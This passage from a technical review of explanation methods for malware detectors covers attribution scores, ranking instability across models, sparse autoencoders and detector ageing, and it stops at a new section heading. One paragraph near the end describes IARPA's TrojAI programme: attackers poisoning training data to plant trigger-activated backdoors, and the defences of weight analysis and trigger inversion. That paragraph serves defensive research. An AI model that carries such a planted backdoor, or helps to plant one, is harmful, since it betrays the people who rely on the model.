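Training might also favour simpler models than those in the proof. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of them tables on subjects such as credit approval and the age of shellfish, and three of them collections of small images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output. The measurements showed whether raising the feature produces a higher output than lowering it, and whether the output responds unusually strongly to the feature.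 They then tried to predict both results from the attributions.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, no method did much better than guessing. The results for Integrated Gradients also depended on the choice of baseline.

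Both questions concern small changes, which suits methods that use only the model's behavior near the input. The image experiments tested single pixels, which few users would care about. Integrated Gradients did well in Warnecke and colleagues' deletion tests, but deleting a feature is much closer to what the method measures than making a small change is. The two sets of results are compatible if a score predicts the effect of removing a feature better than the effect of adjusting it.

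### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model on enough altered inputs to answer it. Suppose a developer wants to know whether raising a feature by up to 5% of its range can raise the output by at least one percentage point, and that the output changes by at most one point for each 1% of the range. If the output rises by a full point somewhere, it must stay above its original value for almost 1% of the range on either side. That stretch covers 2% out of the 5% tested, so a random query has a 40% chance of landing in it, and five queries find it with a probability of 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. If the feature never raises the output, no query can wrongly show that it does.

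The number of queries needed grows quickly when several features can change together. With ten features, the chance per query is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500, and the developer needs about 22,000 queries for a 90% chance of success. (Bilodeau and colleagues give a rounder figure of 20,000.) With twenty features, the developer needs about 210 million. These figures also assume that the model responds well inside the range tested. If it responds only when all ten features are near their upper limits, the chance per query falls to 0.2¹⁰, and the developer needs about 22 million queries.

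The method also needs a known limit on how fast the output can change. A detector whose score jumps at a threshold, such as a decision tree, has no such limit, and random queries can miss a narrow jump. Direct queries take little compute and give a clear answer when testing one or two features. In the VPN detector, many bytes carried the same signal, so somebody first had to work out which bytes to change together.

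Another response is to score groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and gives a positive result for group scores. It also says Bilodeau and colleagues' work offers no clear way forward, which overlooks their method of repeated queries.

### What defenders of the scores answer

Defenders of Shapley values can reply that critics are testing the scores against the wrong question, a reply that came up in a dispute over a different negative result. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that for any number of features, there are yes-or-no functions for which Shapley values misrepresent which features matter. It defines a feature as relevant to an output if the feature belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee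 that output.

Suppose a detector clears files that have a valid signature and are not packed, and flags all others. It flags a file that is both signed and packed. Packing alone guarantees this result, so the signature is irrelevant in Huang and Marques-Silva's sense, and removing it would not change the result. But if the four combinations of signed and packed are equally common in the background set, the signature still has a Shapley value of −1/8, while packing has 3/8.

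*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) adds further evidence and addresses the objection that Shapley values and relevance may simply be different measures of importance. It argues that the scores would still mislead decision-makers, and that under earlier justifications of Shapley values, any feature with no influence should score 0.

That guarantee holds in this example. The signature does influence the detector, since unpacked files pass only if they are signed, and the score of −1/8 correctly reflects that a signature makes a flag less likely on average over the background. But an analyst who reads the score as the signature's effect on this packed file would be wrong, because that effect is zero.

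The same defence applies to Integrated Gradients in the one-feature example. For both A and B, the attribution of 1 is exactly the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues do not dispute this. Their theorem concerns using the score to predict what the model would do, which users do whenever they treat a high score as evidence of reliance.

### One ranking for many models

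Even a method that described every model perfectly could not always give one ranking that was correct for several models. In the two-feature example, the model computing x1 and the model computing x2 are equally accurate, but a correct ranking puts x1 first for the first model and x2 first for the second.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, preprint, May 2026) turns this observation into a theorem. In the paper, a ranking is faithful if it follows the scores of the model it describes, stable if it is the same for all models, and complete if it places one feature of every pair above the other. (This sense of "complete" is unrelated to scores adding up.) Suppose two models rank a pair of features in opposite orders. A complete ranking has to choose one order, and a stable ranking has to keep that order for both models. The ranking is then unfaithful to one of the models,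 so no ranking can have all three properties.

The authors are independent researchers, and they acknowledge that their core proof takes only four lines. The result rests mainly on the assumption that two features can have opposite importance rankings in different models. They argue that this is unavoidable when the features play interchangeable roles in the data and training involves some randomness. The features must be about equally useful as well as correlated. In a dataset of tumour measurements, the perimeter and area of the largest cells had a correlation of 0.98, and their importance ranking switched in 48% of comparisons between models. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and their ranking switched in only 2%.

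Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. The core theorem needs only the assumption about opposite rankings, but the quantitative results also rest on axioms that Lean takes as given. One such result concerns gradient boosting, which builds a model from a sequence of small decision trees, each correcting the errors left by the previous ones. If two features have a correlation of ρ, the trees are predicted to use the favoured feature 1/(1 − ρ²) times as often as the other, which is about 10 times as often at ρ = 0.95. In their experiments, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.6, depending on tree depth. The formula follows from the axioms, but the axioms describe real models only roughly, and Caraker and colleagues call these bounds order-of-magnitude predictions.

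Bilodeau and colleagues proved a limit on what users can infer from attribution methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP. The preprint also misdescribes this earlier theorem as a proof that no method can have both properties.

### How common are conflicting rankings?

To see how often rankings conflict in practice, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 gradient-boosting models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They looked at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5 and called a pair unstable if at least three of the 20 models disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher. At least one pair was unstable in 52 of the datasets (68%). The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

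One unstable pair is enough for a dataset to count, so a dataset with many features has many more chances to do so. The preprint's introduction claims that the most important feature changed in 68% of the datasets, but the survey did not measure this, and an unstable pair may be far down the ranking.

Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models can easily miss an unstable pair. They give the chance of detecting a pair at the 10% threshold as 32% in some places and about 60% in others. Their table supports 32%, and the 60% applies to pairs whose true rate is 15%. But the survey can also overcount, because a pair with a true rate of only 5% has a 7.5% chance of being counted as unstable. If a dataset had 20 such pairs that varied independently, the chance of counting at least one would be 79%. The survey is good evidence that conflicts are common, but the true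 share of affected datasets could be higher or lower than 68%.

The problem affects neural networks as well as decision trees. On the tumour data, 87% of all pairs were unstable across 20 small neural networks. SHAP's sampling explains little of this, because only 11% of pairs were unstable when the calculation was repeated on a single network.

### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy called DASH, which trains many models with different seeds, computes SHAP scores for each and averages the scores. Interchangeable features end up with nearly equal averages, which the analyst reports as a tie. The ranking is then stable, but it is incomplete because it no longer orders every pair of features. On simulated data, averaging over 25 models reduced the rate at which correlated features switched order from 16–19% to 3–4%.

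Real features can require averaging far more models. For the perimeter and area of the tumour cells, the rate was 44.8% with single models, 45.2% with averages of ten and 29.8% with averages of 25. It was zero with averages of 50, but this is probably an artefact, because Caraker and colleagues had trained only 50 models and every average of 50 would have used the same ones. By their formula, about 120 models must be averaged to reach a rate of 5%.

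Averaging over trained models also makes the ranking describe the task rather than any single model. If half of the models compute x1 and the other half compute x2, the two features get equal averages. That is fair as a description of the task, since either feature is enough to predict the label. But a developer deploys only one model. If that model computes x1, the average still gives half of the credit to x2, even though changing x2 never changes the model's output and an attacker would need to change only x1.

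The averages would also be equal if every model computed (x1 + x2)/2, so they can't show whether the models agree. The range of reliance that Fisher and colleagues report would distinguish the two cases. It would run from none to full reliance if some models used only x1 and others only x2, but it would be a single value if every model computed (x1 + x2)/2.

Caraker and colleagues recognise this difference. They say DASH explains what a class of models learns, and for debugging a deployed model they recommend its own SHAP scores, with a warning about instability. But they also recommend DASH for the notices that tell rejected loan applicants why they were refused. In their simulation of 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason for 43.2% of them depended on which of 25 models supplied it. Averaging gives each applicant one consistent reason, but it may not be why the lender's model rejected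 them. An auditor of one deployed model doesn't need a ranking that also fits other models.

### Are explanations of a network's inside unique?

Someone with access to the network's weights might hope to avoid these conflicts by working out how the network computes its output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to do this by looking for an algorithm that a person can follow in the network's internal computations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the field's criteria single out one explanation.

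Researchers trained networks small enough for a program to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 exactly when its two inputs differ. More than one algorithm computes XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

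Méloux and colleagues tried two strategies. In the first, they searched for circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its outputs on their own, and then looked for logical operations that matched the activations of each circuit's units. In the second, they started with a candidate algorithm and searched for units that could hold its intermediate results. They tested a match by replacing those units' activations with the ones from a different input. If the match is right, the network's output should change as the algorithm's does when its intermediate result is replaced in the same way.

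Neither strategy produced a unique answer. Many circuits reproduced the network perfectly, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. When Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms, both passed the replacement test perfectly, each in more than one place in the network.

The replacement test is an intervention with a definite result for each replacement, but several algorithms can fit all the results. Changing either input changes the output under all of these algorithms, so the ambiguity is in how the network computes XOR.

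XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. It has more chances in a larger network, but researchers can't check every alternative explanation there. Finding one that fits therefore doesn't show that it is the only one.

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation needs to be unique. Explanations at different levels of detail can coexist, but the ones they found gave different answers to the same question at the same level, so they conflict. One option is to accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or allows someone to control it. Another is to add stricter criteria or require several kinds of evidence. An explanation that predicts well may be enough for a developer who wants to know how a detector will respond to altered files. The conflict matters more to a developer who wants to remove a shortcut by editing the network,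 because two explanations that place the same step in different units would lead to different edits.

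## Can the features inside a network be extracted?

In the VPN detector, many bytes carried the same signal, so changing three of them had no effect. A network may combine such bytes into one internal feature, such as "this recording has an Ethernet header". An experimenter who knew that feature's direction could edit the feature and test all the bytes at once. Researchers developed the main tools for finding such directions while working on language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word).

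### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

The simplest place to look for a feature is a single neuron, which is one entry in a layer's activations. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties. Shi and colleagues describe two possible causes.

The first is the choice of coordinates. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere with each other, but both neurons change whenever either feature does. An analyst who measured along the two directions could measure each feature separately.

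The second cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. In the smallest case, one neuron represents two independent features, f1 and f2. Each is 1 with a small probability p and 0 otherwise, and the neuron's activation is h = f1 − f2. A later layer can recover f1 as max(0, h) and f2 as max(0, −h). This works unless both features are present, in which case they cancel out and the later layer computes 0 for both. With p = 0.01, that happens for one input in 10,000.

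A linear readout of the same neuron can't explain more than half of the variance in either feature, however rare the features are. A poor linear probe score therefore doesn't show that a feature is absent.

Larger layers have room for many more features. Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, has 2,304 dimensions per layer. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.02 (1/√2,304), where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Measuring one feature along its direction therefore picks up very little of any other single feature. This interference becomes serious only when many features are present at once, so superposition works best when most features are absent from most inputs.

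### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate features from such a layer. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of another model, whose own weights stay fixed. For an activation vector x, its encoder computes one number for each entry in a large dictionary:

z_j = max(0, e_j · x + c_j)

Each entry is a latent, and z_j is that latent's activation. Training sets the vector e_j and the number c_j. The decoder has one direction d_j for each latent and adds these directions up to rebuild x:

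x̂ = b + Σ_j z_j d_j

Here b is a fixed offset, also set in training. Training minimises the average over many inputs of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_j z_j

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which favours rebuilding each x from a few latents. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active and makes the reconstruction worse. Researchers often fix the length of each d_j at 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the latent activations smaller.

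Some newer designs limit the number of active latents directly. TopK keeps only the k largest activations for each input, BatchTopK shares a limit across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 80 to 320 latents active per token. Training each dictionary took about 12 hours on a single graphics processor.

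None of this requires labels. Researchers hope that if the network's features are rare and lie along directions, the most compact description of the activations will use those directions. But the loss does not depend on what later layers do with x, so a direction can help reconstruct x without affecting the model's output.

The latents start out as numbered entries, and researchers name them afterwards. They collect the passages that activate a latent most strongly and ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common. To test a description, Korznikov and colleagues gave it to a second copy of the language model, along with 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 that don't, and had it identify which passages activate the latent. Its accuracy is the latent's interpretability score. This score measures how well the description predicts when the latent is active, but not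 whether the network relies on the latent.

### Evidence that latents correspond to something real

People can often recognise what activates a latent, even without a description. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, studied 56 latents from a language model with 135 million parameters. In each test, they tried to identify which of five passages did not activate a latent that the other four did. They were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and 78% of the time when the passages activated the latent most strongly. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the latents and below 30% for one in seven.

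Stronger evidence comes from interventions. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma-2-2B for the first letters of words and measured how strongly it preferred the correct letter to the others. For the word "short", they set the active latents to zero one at a time. Latent 1085, which is active on variants of "short" such as "SHORT", had a far larger effect than any other.

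They then trained a linear probe to recognise words that start with S, and removed the probe's direction from latent 1085's direction. After this change, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. So the latent includes a component for the first letter, which the model relies on when it spells the word.

Other researchers have used latents to change models for practical purposes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes work that removed bias from classifiers, and a case where switching off latents worked better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (text-search patterns) when labelled data was scarce. But according to the paper, each study examined a single example, and the baselines varied in quality.

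Interventions on latents need careful controls. If an experimenter replaces x with an edited reconstruction, the output may change because of the edit or because the reconstruction was imperfect. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, recommend keeping the original x and adding only the difference that the edit makes:

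x' = x + Σ_j (z'_j − z_j) d_j

Here z'_j is the latent's activation after the edit. Chanin and colleagues likewise kept the reconstruction error in place.

Even a clean edit to a model's activations can change the output through a route that the model does not normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe such a case from earlier work, and two neurons, a and b, are enough to reproduce it. Let a be 1 when the input has some property and 0 otherwise, and suppose that later layers ignore it. Let b be 0 on all real inputs, although later layers would respond if it changed. An experimenter who suspects that the direction (0.71, 0.71) represents the property copies the activation along it from an input with the property, (1, 0), to one without, (0, 0). The second input's activations become (0.5, 0.5), and the output changes because b is now 0.5, a value it never takes on real inputs. A successful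 edit shows that the model responds to a direction, but the experimenter still has to check that real inputs produce similar activations.

### The absorption example

Latent 1085 also shows a problem with naming latents. It would be named "short", but it carries some of the feature "starts with S". Latent 6510 in the same dictionary is active on most words starting with S, but not on "short". Chanin and colleagues call this absorption and trace it to the sparsity penalty.

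Suppose a network that flags Android malware represents two features. Feature 1 is "the app sends text messages" and feature 2 is "the app sends text messages to premium numbers", so feature 2 never occurs without feature 1. Their directions, w1 and w2, are perpendicular and each have length 1. The network's activations are therefore w1 for an ordinary messaging app and w1 + w2 for one that texts premium numbers.

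An analyst would want one latent for each feature. Rebuilding w1 + w2 then takes two latents with an activation of 1 each, which gives a sparsity penalty of 2 (leaving out the factor λ). But training can find a dictionary with a lower penalty, in which the first latent keeps the direction w1 and the second has the merged direction (w1 + w2)/√2, which also has length 1. The second latent alone, with an activation of √2, rebuilds w1 + w2 exactly, and the penalty is about 1.41.

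For this to work, the first latent must be 0 whenever feature 2 is present. Its encoder can do this by computing max(0, (w1 − w2) · x), which is 1 for the ordinary messaging app and 0 for the premium-rate one.

| App | Activations x | One latent per feature | Cost | Merged dictionary | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends no texts | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Sends ordinary texts | w1 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
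| Sends premium texts | w1 + w2 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every input perfectly, so the penalty alone decides between them. If 25% of apps have feature 1 and 5% have both, the average cost falls from 0.30 to 0.27. (In Chanin and colleagues' own proof, the merged direction may be longer than 1, and the cost for the last row falls from 2 to 1.)

An analyst who inspects the first latent will see that it activates only on apps that send text messages, and will naturally name it "sends text messages". But the latent is zero for a fifth of the apps that do so, including all the premium-rate ones. Setting it to zero in a premium-rate app therefore can't change the verdict, even though the detector may still rely heavily on w1.

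Chanin and colleagues used the same frequencies in an experiment with four artificial features in 50 dimensions. The sparse autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only with another, more general one. A weaker form appeared when the strength of the general feature varied. This weaker form also appeared when the specific feature occurred alone 5% of the time, so absorption doesn't require the specific feature to always occur with the general one.

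They also found it in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. Their measure probably misses cases, because it counts a word only when the expected latents are completely inactive and one other latent has a much larger effect than the rest.

### Splitting and missed cases

Splitting is a related failure in which several latents share one feature. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Anyone who finds both can combine them, so splitting is less serious than absorption. But an analyst who finds only one and sets it to zero will underestimate how much the model relies on the feature.

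A latent can also fail to activate on relevant text for no obvious reason. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) asked a language model to write new passages resembling those that activate a latent, then checked whether the latent was active on them. They started with 10,000 latents from a dictionary of about a million and kept 2,061, excluding those that were too rarely active or did not activate on shortened versions of their own examples.

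Of the 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half of the new passages made to resemble their original examples, and 23 on no more than a fifth. People who compared the missed passages with the original examples rated 79% of them indistinguishable, close to the 83% for real examples, so poor imitations explain little of the failure. The 82 latents are only 6% of those with high scores, but the test left out almost 80% of the original sample. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew. An auditor can't tell from a latent's strongest examples which relevant inputs it misses.

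### Different seeds give different latents

If a dictionary contained the network's own features, training it again should produce roughly the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed that sets a sparse autoencoder's initial weights. In dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, only 30% of the latents were shared between seeds. TopK dictionaries varied more between seeds than those trained with the sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break down the activations but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

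Latents that differ between dictionaries may still describe something real. Suppose part of a network's activity spreads evenly over a plane. One dictionary could cover the plane with four directions, each at a right angle to the next, and another could use the same four directions turned by 45 degrees. Both can rebuild every point in the plane, but no latent in one has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with any latent in the other, so a comparison of individual latents would find no close match.

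Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that training runs on artificial data with different seeds recovered the same low-dimensional space but different directions within it. In language models, the latents that reappeared across seeds carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable latents each had little effect and mostly responded to rare details of wording. An analyst can therefore put more trust in a latent that reappears with new seeds, but its name may still be wrong. Absorption could also recur with every seed, because it lowers the sparsity penalty each time.

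Paulo and Belrose changed only the sparse autoencoder, so their dictionaries are different descriptions of the same language model's weights, like the several algorithms that fitted one small XOR network.

### Do random directions score as well?

Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations whose features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation from about 20 of them. The autoencoders had the right number of latents and the right number active at a time. When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match among its latents (a cosine above 0.8). The TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the directions.

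When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, the dictionaries explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. A detector's dictionary could therefore miss the features of a rare attack while representing those of ordinary traffic well.

There is no list of true features for a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal dictionaries with three deliberately restricted versions. The first kept the latents' directions fixed at random values, the second kept the encoder's weights fixed at random values, and the third let the directions change only if their cosine similarity to their random starting points stayed at or above 0.8. If the usual scores measure how well a dictionary finds real features, all three restricted versions should score much worse.

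One of the tests measures editing. For example, an experimenter copies some latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language its people speak. A training procedure determines which latents to copy.

| Dictionary for Gemma-2-2B | Variance explained (JumpReLU) | Editing score (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.85 | 0.72 |
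| Directions within a cosine of 0.8 of a random start | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Interpretability scores were also similar, at 0.90 for a normal BatchTopK dictionary and 0.88 for the version with limited movement. In another test, a classifier had to recognise a concept, such as a text's language, from the single best latent. The normal dictionary and the one with fixed random directions both scored 0.70, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that, with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

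The closest matches came mostly from the dictionary whose directions could move. A direction that has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Unrelated directions in this space typically have a cosine of 0.02, so training could turn each latent a long way towards a real feature. The dictionaries with fully random parts did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing, so those two tests reflect some learning.

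Still, the results undermine the usual scores as evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own features. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a related test in which researchers trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In several settings, the average scores were similar to those for trained models. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the method itself. They did not test crosscoders, which share one dictionary between two models.

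### What the reconstruction leaves out

If a detector's shortcut lies in the 15% of variance left unexplained by a normal dictionary that explains 85%, an analyst could read every latent without finding it. The latents' descriptions lose further information. In their work on spotting the odd passage, Paulo and Belrose mention an earlier attempt to run a language model on activations predicted from such descriptions. The results were mostly negative, so the descriptions didn't capture enough of what the latents contributed.

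A dictionary for one layer also doesn't show how its latents produce those of the next. Transcoders address this by using sparse latents to predict the output of part of a network from that part's input. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, replaced parts throughout a language model with transcoders to draw attribution graphs. Each graph covers one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the possible next tokens, and errors, which represent whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. Its edges show how strongly one node directly affects another.

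The graph traced 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt through latents, a share called the replacement score. The remaining 39% or so came from error nodes, which have no interpretation. The researchers got a satisfying explanation for roughly one in four of the prompts they tried. A graph also describes the replacements more directly than the original model, so an experimenter still has to change the original model's activations to check that that model behaves as the graph predicts.

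The size of the residual doesn't show how much it matters, because a small part of the activations can have a large effect. In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the "J-space", a set of representations in Claude that the model is ready to put into words. According to Anthropic, these are smaller in magnitude than other representations, but Claude depends on them for flexible reasoning. For example, once the representation of "France" is active there, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more complex abilities.

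The researchers also swapped one concept's representation for another's. This reportedly succeeded 59% of the time when they swapped the small J-space component and 5% when they swapped the remainder. A sparse autoencoder minimises squared error, so it could reproduce the large remainder well and still miss much of the smaller component. But no independent group has fully replicated these results. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which shows that the method can run elsewhere but doesn't confirm the swap results.

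### How do latents compare with simple probes?

Researchers who already know what property they want to find can train a linear probe on labelled examples. On the first-letter task, no dictionary that Chanin and colleagues tested matched such a probe. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared the two approaches across many classification datasets. Probes that used latents sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding these probes to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. Latents also showed promise for finding spurious correlations and badly labelled data, but simpler methods achieved similar results.

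In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the same researchers describe this as a repeated pattern. Early results favoured sparse autoencoders, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers had worked hard on the alternative. They had wanted the method to succeed, so bias against it is an unlikely explanation.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in 2025 when they tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. This resembles the problem of detecting new malware. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which also needed little compute. Partly because of this result, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

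Lamsiyah and colleagues examine why other studies report better results. One positive study compared latents with a classifier that read only the activations at a text's last token. The latents' apparent advantage shrank when other researchers used a stronger baseline that combined the activations from all tokens. The choice of baseline cannot explain the whole disagreement, because the studies differ in too many other ways.

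The survey also compares methods for making a model answer in a chosen language. A direction computed from the difference between average activations scored 84.5, while the same approach with latents scored 42.3. But the two methods used different layers, so the latents alone may not explain the gap.

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reply that these tests all start with a known property. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept that a reusable dictionary may still help with exploration. An analyst has to suspect Ethernet headers before building a probe for them, but could come across an unexpected latent while browsing the dictionary. This is the best remaining argument for using sparse autoencoders in an audit, since shortcuts are often properties that nobody thought to check. The negative results for spurious correlations weaken the argument, but they don't rule out discoveries in other settings.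 If a latent suggests a property, an auditor could train a probe for that property and then intervene to test whether the model relies on it.

### What researchers have tried on security tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) applied existing sparse autoencoders to two language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B, processing Java code. They used a buggy version and a fixed version of each function. They looked for the latents whose activations differed most between the two versions in the training pairs, then trained a random forest on those latents. The language models needed no further training.

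| Dataset | Pairs | Best F1 score | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub-Bug Java, recent bugs from public projects | 90 | 0.89 | Gemma 2B |
| Defects4J, real bugs from 17 projects | 488 | 0.76 | GPT-2 Small |
| HumanEval, bugs inserted on purpose | 162 | 0.67 | Gemma 2B |

These scores were higher than those of three neural networks that Melo and colleagues trained for the task. But the highest score comes from the smallest dataset, which has 90 pairs, or 180 functions. Only 36 of these (20%) were used for testing, so chance alone could move the score by ten points in either direction. That left about 144 functions for training the neural networks, which is very few for models with 110 million parameters or more. The comparison also can't show that the latents helped, because Gemma's activations may already have contained the useful information. A simple probe on those activations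 would test this more directly.

It can also be hard to tell whether a latent represents a bug or the operation that contains it. In one example pair, the buggy function adds a slash to a database address even when no database name follows. A latent in GPT-2 Small responded strongly where the code joins parts of the address, which is where the bug occurs. But the corrected function also joins parts of an address, so the latent may represent joining rather than the bug. Testing the latent on many correct functions that build addresses would help distinguish the two.

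*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on TrojAI, a much larger security programme that relied mainly on other methods. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the programme over several years to detect trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and activates with a particular trigger. For example, an attacker might poison an intrusion detector's training data so that the detector ignores any traffic containing the trigger.

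Two main approaches emerged. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights. It is fast and works best on smaller models when the analyst has similar models for comparison, but it is much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion searches for a change to the input that activates the hidden behaviour. It takes more computation, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions. The report also covers interpretability and linear probes, but neither main approach requires naming an internal feature.

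TrojAI is also relevant to ordinary detectors, because models can develop "natural" trojans by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. Some of the programme's methods helped find these. Trigger inversion tests reliance directly, since a successful trigger is a change to the input that alters the output. But methods that worked on images often needed substantial changes to work on language, and removing a trojan completely without damaging the model is still an unsolved problem.

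### Why a byte detector offers less to name

A person can usually see what the passages that activate a latent in a language model have in common, because they are made of words. In a byte detector, the passages would be stretches of machine code, compressed data or file headers, and an analyst would have to parse or disassemble each one before looking for a pattern. The language models that write descriptions for latents would also need the passages prepared in this way.

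Testing the names would also take a lot of expert time. Paulo and Belrose tested 56 latents, usually with at least ten sets of five passages for each, or about 2,800 passages. If an expert needed ten minutes to interpret each stretch of bytes, a test of the same size would take about 470 hours.

A byte detector may also have fewer features to find. A language model benefits from representing many different properties because it has to predict text on almost any subject, whereas a malware detector only has to separate two classes. MalConv passes 128 numbers from its filters to its final layers, and training rewards it only for information that helps to predict the label. If a few properties of the files are enough for that, training does little to make the network represent what the programs do.

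Results from other kinds of network are mixed. DuPlessie (2026), in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, trained sparse autoencoders on a network that had learned a simple task by trial and error. Some of the latents were interpretable, but many were "dead", meaning never active. Sparse autoencoders can therefore find recognisable features outside language, although they may need changes for each type of model.

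Detectors with named inputs are more promising to start with. For a neural network trained on Drebin's features, an analyst could list the permissions and calls shared by the apps that activate a latent. The analyst might then recognise a latent for "sends premium texts" from its inputs, provided they also checked for absorption. With raw bytes, an experimenter can still edit an unnamed latent and measure how the verdict changes. This would show that the detector relies on something along that direction, but the developer would not know what to remove from the data.

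## Why is it hard to tell whether a retrained detector relies on something new?

An explanation describes one version of a detector, but developers regularly replace that version because malware and ordinary software change. After an update, an analyst may find that a permission's attribution score has fallen by a third. The new version may rely less on the permission, but the score could also have fallen because fewer apps now request it, or because the score varies that much between training runs.

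### How quickly detectors age

In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015, to measure how detectors age. They extracted the same kinds of features as Drebin and trained four types of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014. A small neural network missed 2.5% of the malware from held-out months of those years, 52% from 2016 and 2017, and 64% from 2018 to 2025. The other three detectors missed between 64% and 70% in the last period. The neural network's average false-positive rate never exceeded 4%, so it failed mainly by labelling new malware as benign.

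The F1 scores also fell, from 0.97 to 0.48 for the neural network. But F1 depends partly on the proportion of malware in the test data, which varied because Haque and colleagues could not find enough malware for some years. The share of malware that a detector misses doesn't depend on that proportion.

The apps in LAMDA contain 9.69 million distinct strings. Haque and colleagues dropped those that occur in fewer than about one app in 1,000, which left 4,561 features with the same meaning in every year. Using the same features makes detectors from different years easy to compare, but a developer in 2014 could not have known which strings would appear in 2024. In practice, an update often adds features that the old version could not take as input.

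### When developers retrain

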